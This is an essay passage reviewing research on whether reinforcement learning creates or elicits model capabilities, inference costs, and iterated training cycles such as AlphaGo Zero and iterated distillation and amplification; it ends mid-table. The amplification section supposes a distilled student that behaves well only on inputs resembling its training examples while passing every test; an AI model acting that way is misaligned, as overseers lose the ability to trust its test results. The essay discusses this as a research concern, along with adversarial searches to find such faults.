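Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, got past the stall by changing the reward. They based their puzzles on Manufactoria, a 2010 online game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented both the puzzles and a programming language for the solutions, so no model could have seen either before. In one group of puzzles, the factory must accept any tape containing a given pattern of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 0% on these, even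 with 128 attempts at each puzzle.

Ordinary training, which rewarded only complete solutions, made no progress. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. This helped for about 100 steps before progress stopped, with almost no complete solutions. They continued training that model but went back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. Then the success rate rose sharply and ended at about 100%.

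Judged at a budget of 128 attempts, training clearly created a new capability here. No stronger model supplied the solutions, but partial credit showed which failed programs were closest to working. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that adding easier examples to the training data ended a similar stall on another task. Sun and colleagues' trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of what they had been trained on, but did badly on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

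A single training run can expand the range of problems a model can solve for a while, and afterwards only make it more reliable at solving them. *Ring-Zero* (2026) tracked a model with a trillion weights and found that its score at 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while its score at one attempt kept climbing.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on what the model has already learned. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised its scores at both one and 32 attempts. When the model had already trained on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mostly made its existing abilities more reliable. The researchers suggest that the worked solutions had already taught the model most of what it would otherwise have discovered through reinforcement learning.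 A researcher who measures only the last stage of training could therefore wrongly conclude that training creates no new capabilities, because the model gained them at an earlier stage.

### Evidence from agents

An agent can fail because it gets too few attempts or because each attempt is too short. To answer "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?", it has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. If the harness allows only one search per attempt, more attempts help much less than a second search would.

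Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, measure PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt has at most T rounds of interaction with the environment. They define an agent's *capability boundary* at depth T as the set of problems for which this probability is above zero as k grows without limit. Training achieves *expansion* if it adds a problem to that set. It achieves an *efficiency improvement* on a problem the agent could already solve if it raises the success rate for a single attempt.

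They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 200 questions, all of which required searching. One learned by GRPO, from a verdict on its final answer. The other imitated expert demonstrations. The table shows how many of 100 test problems each version solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt for the last two rows:

| Test problems | Original | GRPO | Imitation | Gained by GRPO | Lost by GRPO |
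|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, no searching | 84 | 84 | 89 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 85 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 73 | 5 | 1 |

On the dependent searches, the GRPO version was slightly worse than the original at one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) but overtook it after about four attempts. Yue and colleagues found the reverse pattern. Zhai and colleagues present their result as the first demonstration that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do.

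The evidence for that claim is weak. If the six problems whose results changed had been equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. Such differences arise easily. In the maths row, the imitation-trained version solved five more problems than the original, although neither version was trained on maths. The evidence for a difference between the two trained versions is stronger. On the dependent searches, the GRPO version solved nine problems that the imitation version missed and missed only one that the imitation version solved. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

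Zhai and colleagues' own account of the mechanism also fits poorly with the word "expansion". They found that GRPO mainly shifted the agent towards strategies that the original model already used occasionally. Their formal definition places a problem inside the original model's boundary if the model could solve it even once in a billion attempts, so 64 failed attempts can't show that a problem was outside it.

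*KARL* (2026), a paper from the software company Databricks, reports a larger effect. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the open model GLM 4.5 Air as an agent that searches document collections. They trained one version to write reports from biomedical abstracts. Such reports are scored by how many of the expected facts they contain, so the researchers used the best score among k attempts in place of pass@k. After three rounds of training, the new model scored as well in one attempt as the original did in its best of eight, and the new model's best of two beat the original's best of 16.

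Another version learned to identify people or things from scattered clues. The researchers excluded from its training the practice questions that the original had failed in all 16 attempts. The trained model solved 37.2% of these at least once in 16 attempts. None of the questions that the original had always answered correctly became unsolvable. So practice on questions of medium difficulty carried over to harder ones.

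Sixteen attempts is a small number, though. A model with a 2% success rate fails 16 times in a row about 72% of the time, so the original model would have solved some of the "unsolved" questions with another 16 attempts. Running those attempts would show how many. In Yue and colleagues' tests, the original models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with the trained ones, and the *KARL* curves stop before that range.

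A further experiment suggests that most of the gain from training came from better summarising, a skill the original model already had in a weaker form. The harness has the model summarise the agent's history when it gets too long. The original model answered 44% of test questions with its own summaries and 54% with the trained model's. The trained model answered 57% with its own summaries, but only 46% with the original model's.

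### Accessible support

Li and Liu's *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (May 2026) tries to put these results into one framework. It defines a model's *accessible support* as the set of behaviours the model can practically produce with finite budgets for sampling, search and training. Training counts as elicitation if it changes the probabilities of behaviours within this set, and as creation if it changes the set itself. Knowing whether the method was imitation or reinforcement learning isn't enough to tell which has happened.

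Their mathematics starts from a common form of reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving away from its original probabilities. The penalty is a number β times the KL divergence between the new model and the original. If p₀(y) is the original probability of answer y and R(y) its reward, the ideal outcome is

q(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training tilts the original probabilities towards high rewards, and a smaller β allows a steeper tilt.

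If a correct answer has an original probability of 0.01 and a popular wrong one has 0.5, the correct answer overtakes the wrong one when the difference in reward, divided by β, exceeds ln 50 (about 3.9), because the wrong answer starts out 50 times as likely. If correct answers earn 1 and all others earn 0, this happens once β falls below about 0.26. At β = 0.3, the correct answer has a probability of 22% and the wrong one still leads with 39%. At β = 0.2, the correct answer has 60% and the wrong one 20%. A small change in β can therefore look like a sudden new ability, even though the original model already gave the correct answer 1% of the time.

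In principle, the formula can also make an answer with a probability of one in a hundred million overtake the popular one, if its reward is higher by about 17.7β. But training can't apply the tilt to an answer until the model has sampled it. Sun and colleagues drew 768 attempts per training step. At that rate, the first success would take about 130,000 steps on average.

Li and Liu distinguish four regimes:

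| Regime | The original model | What training needs |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Often behaves as wanted | Examples or preferences that make it consistent |
| Tail reweighting | Succeeds rarely, but within the budget | A way to select the rare successes |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Can't keep up a series of unlikely steps | Search, tools or feedback on intermediate steps |
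| Unsupported | Gives the behaviour no probability at all | New information, more pretraining or a different design |

Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. A complete attempt succeeds about once in ten billion tries. If a verifier checks every step and the harness repeats only the failed ones, the model needs about ten tries per step, or 100 in total. Training on the solutions found this way could make the model reliable at the whole series. Partial credit played a similar role in the factory puzzles. Li and Liu accept that reinforcement learning can create capabilities in such cases, but they attribute the new capabilities to the search or feedback that comes with it.

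### The boundary moves with the budget

Strictly speaking, the unsupported regime is almost empty. A language model gives some probability to every possible next token, and therefore to nearly every text that fits its length limit. If "could already produce" meant any probability above zero, the original model could already produce every proof and program, and training would never create a new capability. Li and Liu reject this standard for that reason, and Yue and colleagues likewise note that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution.

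Any useful boundary therefore depends on a chosen number of attempts. On the factory puzzles, the original model failed at least 12,800 times in a row if the researchers measured its 0% score on the group's 100 test puzzles. In that case, its average success rate was probably below about one in 4,000, but nobody knows how far below. If it was one in 10,000, training created a capability by the standard of 128 attempts but only elicited an existing one by the standard of 50,000. *KARL* used 16 attempts, Zhai and colleagues 64, and Yue and colleagues as many as 1,024, so a result that counts as expansion in one paper might not count in another.

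The boundary also depends on the sampling method. Yue and colleagues used a common setting that, at each position, keeps only the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 95% and discards the rest. The model then can't produce a solution that depends on a discarded token, however many attempts it gets, although the same weights could produce it under a different setting.

A large sampling budget also requires a good verifier to pick out the correct answers. Harding and Sharadin's definition of capability requires reliable success. Under that definition, a model that is right 2% of the time lacks the capability when it answers once, but may have it inside a harness that draws 100 answers and checks them.

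Li and Liu concede that accessible support has no single correct measurement. The distinction is still useful because the number of attempts needed can vary enormously. Fifty attempts take little compute, but almost no answer is worth the compute for a hundred million. Researchers can avoid much of the argument by publishing the whole curve of scores against attempts, along with the sampling settings, instead of declaring a capability new or old.

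### What different kinds of guidance can add

Whether training gives a successor a new capability depends largely on where its training examples came from. Suppose the billing company's harness draws 16 programs per task from the old model, and an automatic check selects one for training. The old model then produced every example within 16 attempts, and the check added only information about which program is right. On the practised tasks, training therefore counts as elicitation if we define the old model's capability as what it can do in 16 attempts. This almost certainly applies to the whole-cents rule, because if the old model follows it unaided 40% of the time on every task, it has a 99% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts.

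Such a successor may still solve other tasks that its predecessor couldn't. The *KARL* agent solved questions that it had never practised and that its predecessor had failed 16 times. So although the source of the training data limits which examples the successor sees, it doesn't determine what the successor learns from them.

A human correction can add something that a realistic amount of sampling wouldn't find. Suppose the reviewer tells the assistant to post refunds to ledger account 48207316. Without a clue, a model would guess those eight digits about once in a hundred million attempts, but a successor trained on the corrected code can produce them immediately. In practice, training has created something new, though it is a fact, which most people wouldn't call a skill. Other corrections only make an existing habit more consistent. The company can tell which kind a correction is by checking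 how often the old model produces the corrected behaviour without being told.

Tool results can also bring in new information. A search can return a document the model has never seen, and a failed unit test can show which part of a program needs work. Test feedback can help the model get past a problem it would otherwise be stuck on, because it can repair the program one step at a time. If the successor then trains on the finished programs, it learns from solutions that its predecessor would almost never have written in a single unaided attempt.

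Learning from a stronger teacher is the most direct way for a student model to gain methods it lacks, as the DeepSeek-R1 student showed. But training on better examples can also narrow the range of methods a model tries. In Zhai and colleagues' experiment, the original model tried about 40 different sequences of searches per question over 64 attempts, while the version trained to imitate expert demonstrations tried about 15. On the questions with dependent searches, the trained version solved three problems that the original had not and failed seven that the original had solved.

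To find out which effect training had, the billing company can give the old model and its successor many unaided attempts each at tasks kept out of the training. It should also run a second batch of attempts with the old model. The number of tasks the old model solves only in the second batch shows how many would have looked "new" by chance.

The comparison also depends on whether the old model is tested with its guidance. The small model that learned eight-digit addition could at first do the sums only by writing out its working, since a blind guess is right about once in a hundred million tries. After training on its own final answers, it could do them without the working. This was a new capability compared with the old model answering at once, but the old model could already do the same sums by writing out its working, which took far more tokens.

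## If a successor does the same work more cheaply, is it more capable?

For a company that buys millions of answers, getting the same answers with far fewer tokens can be the only reason to train a successor. Whether the saving is also a gain in capability depends on how much anyone would have paid for the old system's answers.

### When training pays for itself

Training the successor pays for itself after C/s answers, where C is the cost of training and s is the cost of a refined answer minus the cost of a successor's answer.

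Suppose the old billing assistant needs several calls to finish a task, each with the notes attached, for a total of $0.50. The successor finishes the task in one call for $0.05. Training it cost $2 million, including collecting examples. At a saving of $0.45 per task, the company breaks even after about 4.4 million tasks. That takes about 15 months at 10,000 tasks a day, or about six weeks at 100,000 a day.

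This assumes that the two systems' answers are equally good. If the successor makes five more mistakes in every 100 answers, and each costs $5 to fix, the mistakes add $0.25 to the average cost of an answer. The saving per answer drops from $0.45 to $0.20, and the company needs 10 million uses to break even.

The calculation also assumes that the successor is cheaper to run, which is often false. Reinforcement learning trains *reasoning models* to write long private reasoning, and the customer pays for all of it.

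### Paying for longer reasoning

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate how much of a reasoning model's improvement comes from the training and how much from the extra tokens. He used test results for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, which can reason at greater or lesser length, and the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which doesn't do this kind of reasoning. He assumed that Anthropic had built Sonnet 3.7 from that version of Sonnet 3.5.

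He plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, with tokens on a logarithmic scale. The results fell roughly on a straight line, so each doubling of tokens raised the score by about the same amount. The older model's score lay slightly below the line, and the vertical gap estimates how much training improved the score at the same answer length. The rest of the improvement came from longer answers.

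| Test | Gain at the old length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition maths) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longest reasoning used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's answers and cost about 30 times as much. Ord infers that most of the benefit of this training comes with a cost that recurs at every use, so selling more uses doesn't lower that cost per use. In the break-even formula, the saving is negative, so only better answers can justify the training.

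The data come from one pair of models and three tests. A straight line also can't continue indefinitely, because scores can't exceed 100%. Ord tried S-shaped curves on the AIME data and found that the gain at the old length was still by far the smaller part. If Anthropic had also improved Sonnet 3.7 in other ways, some of that smaller part would not come from reinforcement learning, which would strengthen his conclusion. An earlier estimate from the research group Epoch AI divided the credit about equally, by testing the reasoning model with its thinking switched off. But Ord points out that even then the model wrote about twice as much as its predecessor.

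His percentages are a better guide to how much of the gain requires extra inference compute than to what caused it. The new model gained 28 points on MATH by reasoning for longer, but Ord says that training taught it to use that length productively. As with the harness and the model on ARC-AGI-3, dividing the credit between training and longer reasoning takes four scores, and the score for the old model with 30 times the tokens is missing. Suppose the old model had used those tokens for a vote among 30 short answers and gained 20 points. Then only 8 of the 28 points would have needed the training. If the vote had gained nothing, all 28 would have needed both the training and the extra tokens.

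Nor does training have to make answers longer, as the shorter answers from SDPO and SD-Zero showed.

### Bigger bills for bigger jobs

A model may also cost more to run because it is doing larger tasks. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates two reasons for rising costs. The model may cost more relative to what a person would charge for the same task, or it may take on tasks that would take a person longer, at the same fraction of the human cost. Only the first brings AI closer to being uneconomic.

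Suppose an engineer costs $120 an hour. Last year's model completes one-hour tasks for $6, and this year's completes four-hour tasks for $24. The cost per task has quadrupled, but it is still 5% of what the engineer would cost for the same task. If the new model cost $240 for a four-hour task, it would be half as expensive as the engineer, and another increase by the same factor would make it more expensive than the engineer.

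Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was like the $24 model, with exceptions such as the work behind the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its essay illustrates the argument with graphs of data it labels as made up, so it clarifies the question but does not answer it.

METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes in half of its attempts. It has published a chart of how the horizon grows as more money is spent running the model. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord used the chart to work out an hourly rate for each model, dividing the cost of a task by the hours a person would need. Each model's rate is lowest at a particular task length, and these lowest rates ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 to $40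 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer.

Beyond that point, each extra minute of task length costs more. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it still failed half the time. Ord warns that METR's prices for the OpenAI models were estimates and may be several times too high, which makes any comparison with human wages doubtful. The ninefold rise for GPT-5 is more reliable, because a wrong price would change both of its rates by the same factor.

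Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates at their cheapest point, which is weak evidence against Redwood Research's guess. The evidence is weak because it comes from only a handful of models, and the doubtful OpenAI prices are among the highest. A better test would fix the spending at, say, a tenth of the human cost and track the length of the longest task each new model can complete for that money. For GPT-5, that would be about 45 minutes on Ord's figures.

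For MATH, the distinction supports Ord's view, since the questions stayed the same while the number of tokens used to answer them multiplied. But if a model could only do one-hour jobs, and its successor does four-hour jobs for the same fraction of a human's wage, the successor is plainly more capable, even though each job costs more.

### How long the high price lasts

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer reasoning, but disputes how long the added expense lasts. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold over those eight months, which is equivalent to about fivefold in a year.

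The cost of a given level of performance is falling because developers train models to reason more concisely, smaller models learn from the reasoning of larger ones, and better software and chips make each token cheaper to produce. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that this cost falls five- to tenfold a year. It adds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the true fall may be slower. Models below a certain size may also never make good general agents, however well they are distilled.

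The two sides also disagree about how much a model gains from more training. Ord compared two curves in OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model. With 100 times the reasoning per question, the score on AIME rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times the reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33% to 66%, and at that rate matching the first gain would take about 10,000 times the training. Epoch AI replies that OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, that the curves have few points, and that a better training method can more than double the slope. These objections are reason enough to distrust the 10,000 figure, but they don't show that training is the better use of compute. Epoch AI agrees that when a model can solve a task by thinking longer, doing so often takes less compute than more reinforcement learning.

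### What the price figures measure

Price studies support the claim that existing levels of performance soon become cheap. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated what it cost to run whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. This cost includes the extra tokens that reasoning models use, which a price per token would miss. Among the models that offered the best value at the time, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on AIME. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, the estimate was 4.7-fold, but it was based on only 13 data points and was also compatible with no fall.

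They then tried to separate the causes. Anyone can run an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published), so competition should already keep its price near the cost of the computing. A slower fall among open-weight models would suggest that part of the general fall came from shrinking profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues also allowed for hardware costs, which drop about 30% a year. Dividing their published rates gives these yearly factors, which multiply to the total apart from rounding:

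| Source of the fall | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Competition (all models compared with open-weight ones) | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Everything else | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

Internalisation belongs in the row for everything else, along with better training data, designs that use only part of the network for each token, and every other technical improvement. The study can't show how much of the threefold fall came from students that learned to work without a teacher's guidance. The threefold figure also depends on which models are included. The price of a given GPQA score fell 1.2-fold a year when all open-weight models were included instead of only the best-value ones, which is less than the saving from hardware alone.

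A later report for Epoch AI, by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, found that prices had fallen even faster since 2023, by about 13-fold a year, across five tests of maths, science and games. According to *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, on the Portuguese technology site Pplware, getting 81% of GPQA questions right cost $0.30 a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna. On average, prices fell 66% a quarter when a level of performance was new and 32% a quarter two years later. Emberson and Roodman suggest, but did not test, that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until rivals catch up. The Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out that the cost of producing the answers need not be falling as fast as the price.

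Some of the apparent fall in price may also come from models that saw the test questions, or close copies of them, in training. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined thousands of benchmark scores into one capability scale and compared list prices per token at constant capability. These prices fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu then removed six benchmarks that showed signs of having leaked into training data. The ranking of the models hardly changed, but the logarithmic rate of decline fell by more than half in two of his three analyses. In the third, the slowdown could be due to chance. He could not establish any decline in the price per completed task, partly because his token counts came from a single summer.

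Zhu also found that the price of any one model fell only about 7% a year. Nearly all the progress came from new models that did more for a similar price. The billing company therefore benefits little from falling prices if it keeps its old model, and much more if it moves its harness to a new one every few months. If such moves shrink the successor's $0.45 advantage fivefold each year, the total saving at 10,000 uses a day would never exceed about $1 million, so the company would never recover its $2 million. At 100,000 uses a day, it would still break even in about seven weeks.

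### The same answers for less, or more answers for the same money

Suppose a successor gives exactly the answers that the old system gave with its harness, at a tenth of the price. Anyone with enough money could have bought those answers before the training began. The successor solves no new problems, so it seems natural to call the change a gain in efficiency. Cheaper answers alone don't make a model more capable, because a vendor can lower its prices without training anything. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their token prices within six weeks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*.

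If an evaluator sets the budget in dollars, a price cut alone can make a model look more capable. Setting the budget in computation avoids this problem and still gives an advantage to a successor that needs less computation per answer. Counting tokens would be simpler but less fair, because a large model uses more computation per token than a small one.

The argument for calling a cheaper successor more capable is that nobody has an unlimited budget, and any usable definition of what a model can do already assumes a limit on attempts. Epoch AI imagines an AI that can copy the web interface of a complex economic model, at first for $50,000, a year later for $5,000 and after two years for $500. Suppose a human team would do the job for $8,000. In the first year nobody uses the AI, because people are cheaper. The first price fall makes the AI worth using for the job. The second, also tenfold,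 only saves money on work that the AI was already doing.

Progress at a fixed budget can also be measured. Gundlach and colleagues compared how fast scores rose with and without an adjustment for the cost of running the test. Among the best-value models, a GPQA score of 50% would rise in a year to about 79% without the adjustment and about 66% with it. Higher spending therefore accompanied roughly half the progress on GPQA, but less than half on AIME and SWE-bench Verified. They suggest that reinforcement learning may have raised scores on those two tests without directly raising the cost of use. Their AIME result is hard to reconcile with Ord's, in which 92% of the gain came from longer reasoning. But Ord compared a new model with its immediate predecessor, while the data from Gundlach and colleagues also cover the following months, when later models could reach the same score at lower cost.

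The price of setting a new record has meanwhile kept rising. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running the best available model on these tests cost 3 to 18 times as much each year. Efficiency gains and new abilities therefore often arrive in different models, which is easier to see with invented figures. The table gives the percentage of a company's tasks that each system can complete if the company sets a limit on spending per task:

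| Limit per task | Old system with harness | Successor A | Successor B | Successor C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| $0.50 | 40 | 60 | 45 | 40 |
| $5 | 60 | 75 | 45 | 60 |
| $50 | 75 | 80 | 45 | 80 |
| $500 | 80 | 80 | 45 | 90 |

Successor A does everything the old system did at a tenth of the cost. If the company had $500 to spend on each task, it would notice only the saving. With only $5 per task, it would find that A completes 15 more tasks in every 100 than the old system, and it would hardly care that the old system could have done those tasks for $50 each.

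Successor B is as cheap as A on routine work but, much like the brittle distilled models that Epoch AI describes, can't solve harder tasks when more money is spent on it. It beats the old system at $0.50 but loses to it at $5. A company that tested B only on routine tasks would see the same tenfold saving as with A and might discard a harness it still needed.

Successor C saves nothing on routine work, but with a $500 budget it completes tasks that the old system can't complete for the same amount. Epoch AI thinks reinforcement learning has had this effect on many of METR's longer tasks, which earlier models couldn't have done with any amount of inference compute.

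The money saved by using a cheaper successor can also pay for further attempts. Suppose the old billing assistant gets 80% of tasks right with its harness at $0.50 each, and the successor gets 70% right alone at $0.05. If an automatic check can identify correct answers and the successor's failures are independent, allowing a second attempt raises its success rate to 91% for at most $0.10 per task, plus the cost of the check. But if it fails on the same 30% of tasks every time, perhaps because they all involve yen, the second attempt adds nothing, and only the old system can do any of them.

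## Can refinement and retraining feed each other?

A company that has trained one successor can put it in a harness, keep the better work that the two produce together, train another model on that work, and repeat the cycle from a higher starting point. Suppose the new billing assistant uses whole cents without a reminder. The human reviewer, who no longer has to correct prices, notices that the assistant books late-night payments to the wrong day. A note about time zones fixes this, and the company trains that lesson into the next model.

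The first turn of the cycle works because the model M does better with its harness H than alone. The second turn works only if a harness also improves the successor M′, and the whole cycle is worthwhile only if M′ with its harness outperforms M with H. If M′ has learned everything it can from its harness, the training has succeeded, but the cycle ends unless someone builds a better harness.

### The cycle in board games

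The best-known success is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind published in 2017. Ord describes how the program learned in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025). Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the current player's chance of winning. The network can play without search by choosing the move it rates highest, but it plays much better with *Monte Carlo tree search*, a procedure that calls the network thousands of times to explore promising moves and replies and arrives at better probabilities for the next move.

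In each round, AlphaGo Zero played 25,000 games against itself, using search to choose moves for both sides. Training then moved the network's move probabilities closer to those the search had reached, and its estimates of who would win closer to the actual results. The next round of search used this improved network. The longest run lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds.

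By the end, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search. (Elo is a scale on which the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game.) Without search, its network reached 3,055, about the level of a human professional. The best human players were in the low 3,000s, and AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, was at 3,739.

Search therefore still helped enormously after 40 days of training the network to imitate it. The Elo formula gives the weaker player an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) for a rating difference of d. With d = 2,130, the network alone would win about one game in 211,000 against itself with search, though the formula isn't reliable for such extreme differences. According to Ord, progress stopped when the network could no longer meaningfully improve its predictions of what the search would choose. This is the same limit on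 absorbing a harness, but the cycle still produced the strongest Go program of its time because each network only had to be good enough to make the next search better.

Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber developed the same idea independently in 2017 and called it *expert iteration*. The "expert" is the slow search, and the "apprentice" is the fast network that learns from it and then guides the next search.

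Go suits this method unusually well. The rules determine who won, so the program always has a correct result to learn from. Self-play also provides an opponent of the right strength at every stage, because the opponent improves along with the player. Billing tasks, by contrast, don't get harder as the assistant improves, so somebody has to find new ones once it solves them all.

### Preserving trustworthiness from round to round

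Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also arrived at the cycle in 2017, but his goal was to make a system more capable without losing the human control that a weaker system allows. His scheme is now known as *iterated distillation and amplification*.

In the amplification step, a person answers a hard question with the help of many copies of the current model. If the question is whether a company should sign a contract with a payment processor, the person might have one copy check the fees, another the liability clauses and a third the refund rules, then combine their answers. In the distillation step, a new model learns to give the combined answer directly. The person then works with copies of the new model on harder questions.

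Amplification should produce a system that can do more than the person or the model alone. That system should still be trying to do what the person wants, because the person makes the decisions and the assistants are trustworthy. Distillation should make the system run quickly and with little compute, without changing what it is trying to do.

The main objection is that distillation compares the student with its teacher only on a sample of questions, and a student can match the teacher on all of them while following a different rule elsewhere. The billing successor that learned to use whole cents only in invoices is a harmless example. A loss of skill usually lowers a test score, but a student that behaves well only when its work resembles the training examples could score perfectly. Every copy the person consults in the next round would then have the same fault, so asking several copies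 wouldn't expose it.

Rare faults also become more likely to appear over many rounds. If each distillation had a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault that nobody noticed, the chance of at least one such fault in 50 rounds would be about 39%. Christiano's plan therefore also depends on methods for finding these faults, such as deliberately searching for inputs that make the student misbehave. AlphaGo Zero's ratings can't settle this dispute, since they measure only how well the program plays.

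### Thinking in order to train

Ord distinguishes between using extra inference compute to answer customers' questions, which he calls *inference at deployment*, and using it to produce material for training the next model, which he calls *inference during training*. Ten minutes of reasoning about a maths problem takes the same compute in both cases. At deployment it gives one customer an answer, but during training it may benefit every later user through what the next model learns.

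On one view, this second use is the main reason to build reasoning models. When such a model reaches a correct answer after many mistakes, its developer can delete the mistakes and train the next model on the clean solution. The long reasoning then plays the same role as AlphaGo Zero's search. A developer might never sell its most expensive model and instead use it to train smaller, faster ones. Ord mentions suggestions that OpenAI used many runs of o1 to help train its successor, o3.

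His rough figures for a model of GPT-4's size show why the idea is attractive. Such a model trains on about 10 trillion tokens and writes about 1,000 per answer, so after 10 billion answers it has written as many tokens as it trained on. If the developer makes every answer 100 times as long, answering customers takes 100 times as much computation as processing the original training text. If the developer instead uses the longer reasoning on 10 million practice problems, the model writes a trillion tokens, a tenth of the training text. The calculation assumes that every token takes the same amount of computation, and it leaves out the computation needed to train on the results.

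For a language model, one round might turn GPT-4o into a reasoning system, then train a successor to give that system's final answers without the hidden reasoning. Forethought's essay calls this a plausible route to rapid progress, but says it could fail if the cycle levels off quickly, takes too long per round, or needs a larger model each time to absorb what the previous system learned. Gai and colleagues' experiments give some support to the last concern, because the students matched their teachers only when the students were larger.

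The method also needs a way to recognise good results, which is harder outside maths and coding. For essays, Ord suggests having the model write many, edit them over several rounds, and keep those that score best for originality, insight and lack of errors. But if the model scores its own essays, its successor will learn its preferences as well as its skills.

If most of the extra compute goes into training, outsiders may not see the results for some time. Ord warns that a company could make its best model much more capable before anyone else knew, which would leave regulators and the public less time to prepare.

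### What a second round of refinement adds

Published experiments with current models have run far fewer rounds than AlphaGo Zero did. In one of the most complete tests, Wang, Liu and colleagues improved a harness for an image-generation model, trained the harness's benefits into the model, and then improved the harness again (*Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation*, 2026).

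The image model, Z-Image-Turbo, is a *diffusion model*, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an image appears. The harness uses a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to turn a user's request into up to ten yes-or-no questions about the image. It then checks the image against these questions and rewrites the prompt if anything is missing, for up to five attempts. The harness can also use lessons from earlier tasks to write *skills*, which here are instructions for improving a request before the first attempt.

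For training, the researchers adapted on-policy context distillation to images. Only the teacher received the best prompt the harness had found, and at each step of the student's own image, training moved the student's next change closer to the teacher's. These are the average scores on four tests:

| | Image model alone | With harness, no skills | With harness and skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.5 | 79.3 | 81.8 |
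| Trained model | 65.1 | 82.3 | 84.2 |

By itself, the trained model kept only 21% of the full harness's benefit. This isn't surprising, because the training passed on better prompts, but the harness also checks several images and picks one, which a model that makes a single image can't do.

With the harness but no skills, the trained model averaged 82.3, slightly more than the original model with skills. Wang and colleagues conclude that the trained model had absorbed much of what the skills did. The evidence for this is weaker than the average suggests, because the trained model scored 0.3 to 1.6 points lower than the original with skills on three of the four tests and 4.3 points higher on the fourth, R2I-Bench. The training prompts also included the harness's ordinary revisions, so measuring the skills' contribution would require training another copy on prompts from the harness without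 skills.

Wang and colleagues then deleted the old skills and used the harness to generate new ones for the trained model. The new skills raised the score on three tests, by up to 5.7 points, but lowered it by 4.2 points on R2I-Bench. Wang and colleagues suggest that the high starting score on that test left less room for improvement. That could explain a small gain, but it hardly explains a loss. On average, the new skills added 1.83 points, compared with 2.55 for the first set.

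Some of the final score may come from writing skills a second time, so a second set of skills written for the original model would have been a useful comparison. The experiment included one weight update and two rounds of skill writing, with a separately trained version of the image model for each test. Wang and colleagues say it doesn't show what many rounds would do.

### Does training add to a harness that has stopped improving?

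In *SIA*, Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) gave one AI agent control of both refinement and retraining. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the full record of another agent's work, then chose whether to rewrite that agent's harness or train its model, gpt-oss-120b. The design allows the two kinds of change to alternate freely. But in the three tasks the paper reports, Claude edited the harness until the scores levelled off and then switched to training. The paper describes a single switch in each task and doesn't report how many rounds of edits or training came before and after it.

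| Task | First harness | Best harness | After weight training |
|---|---|---|---|
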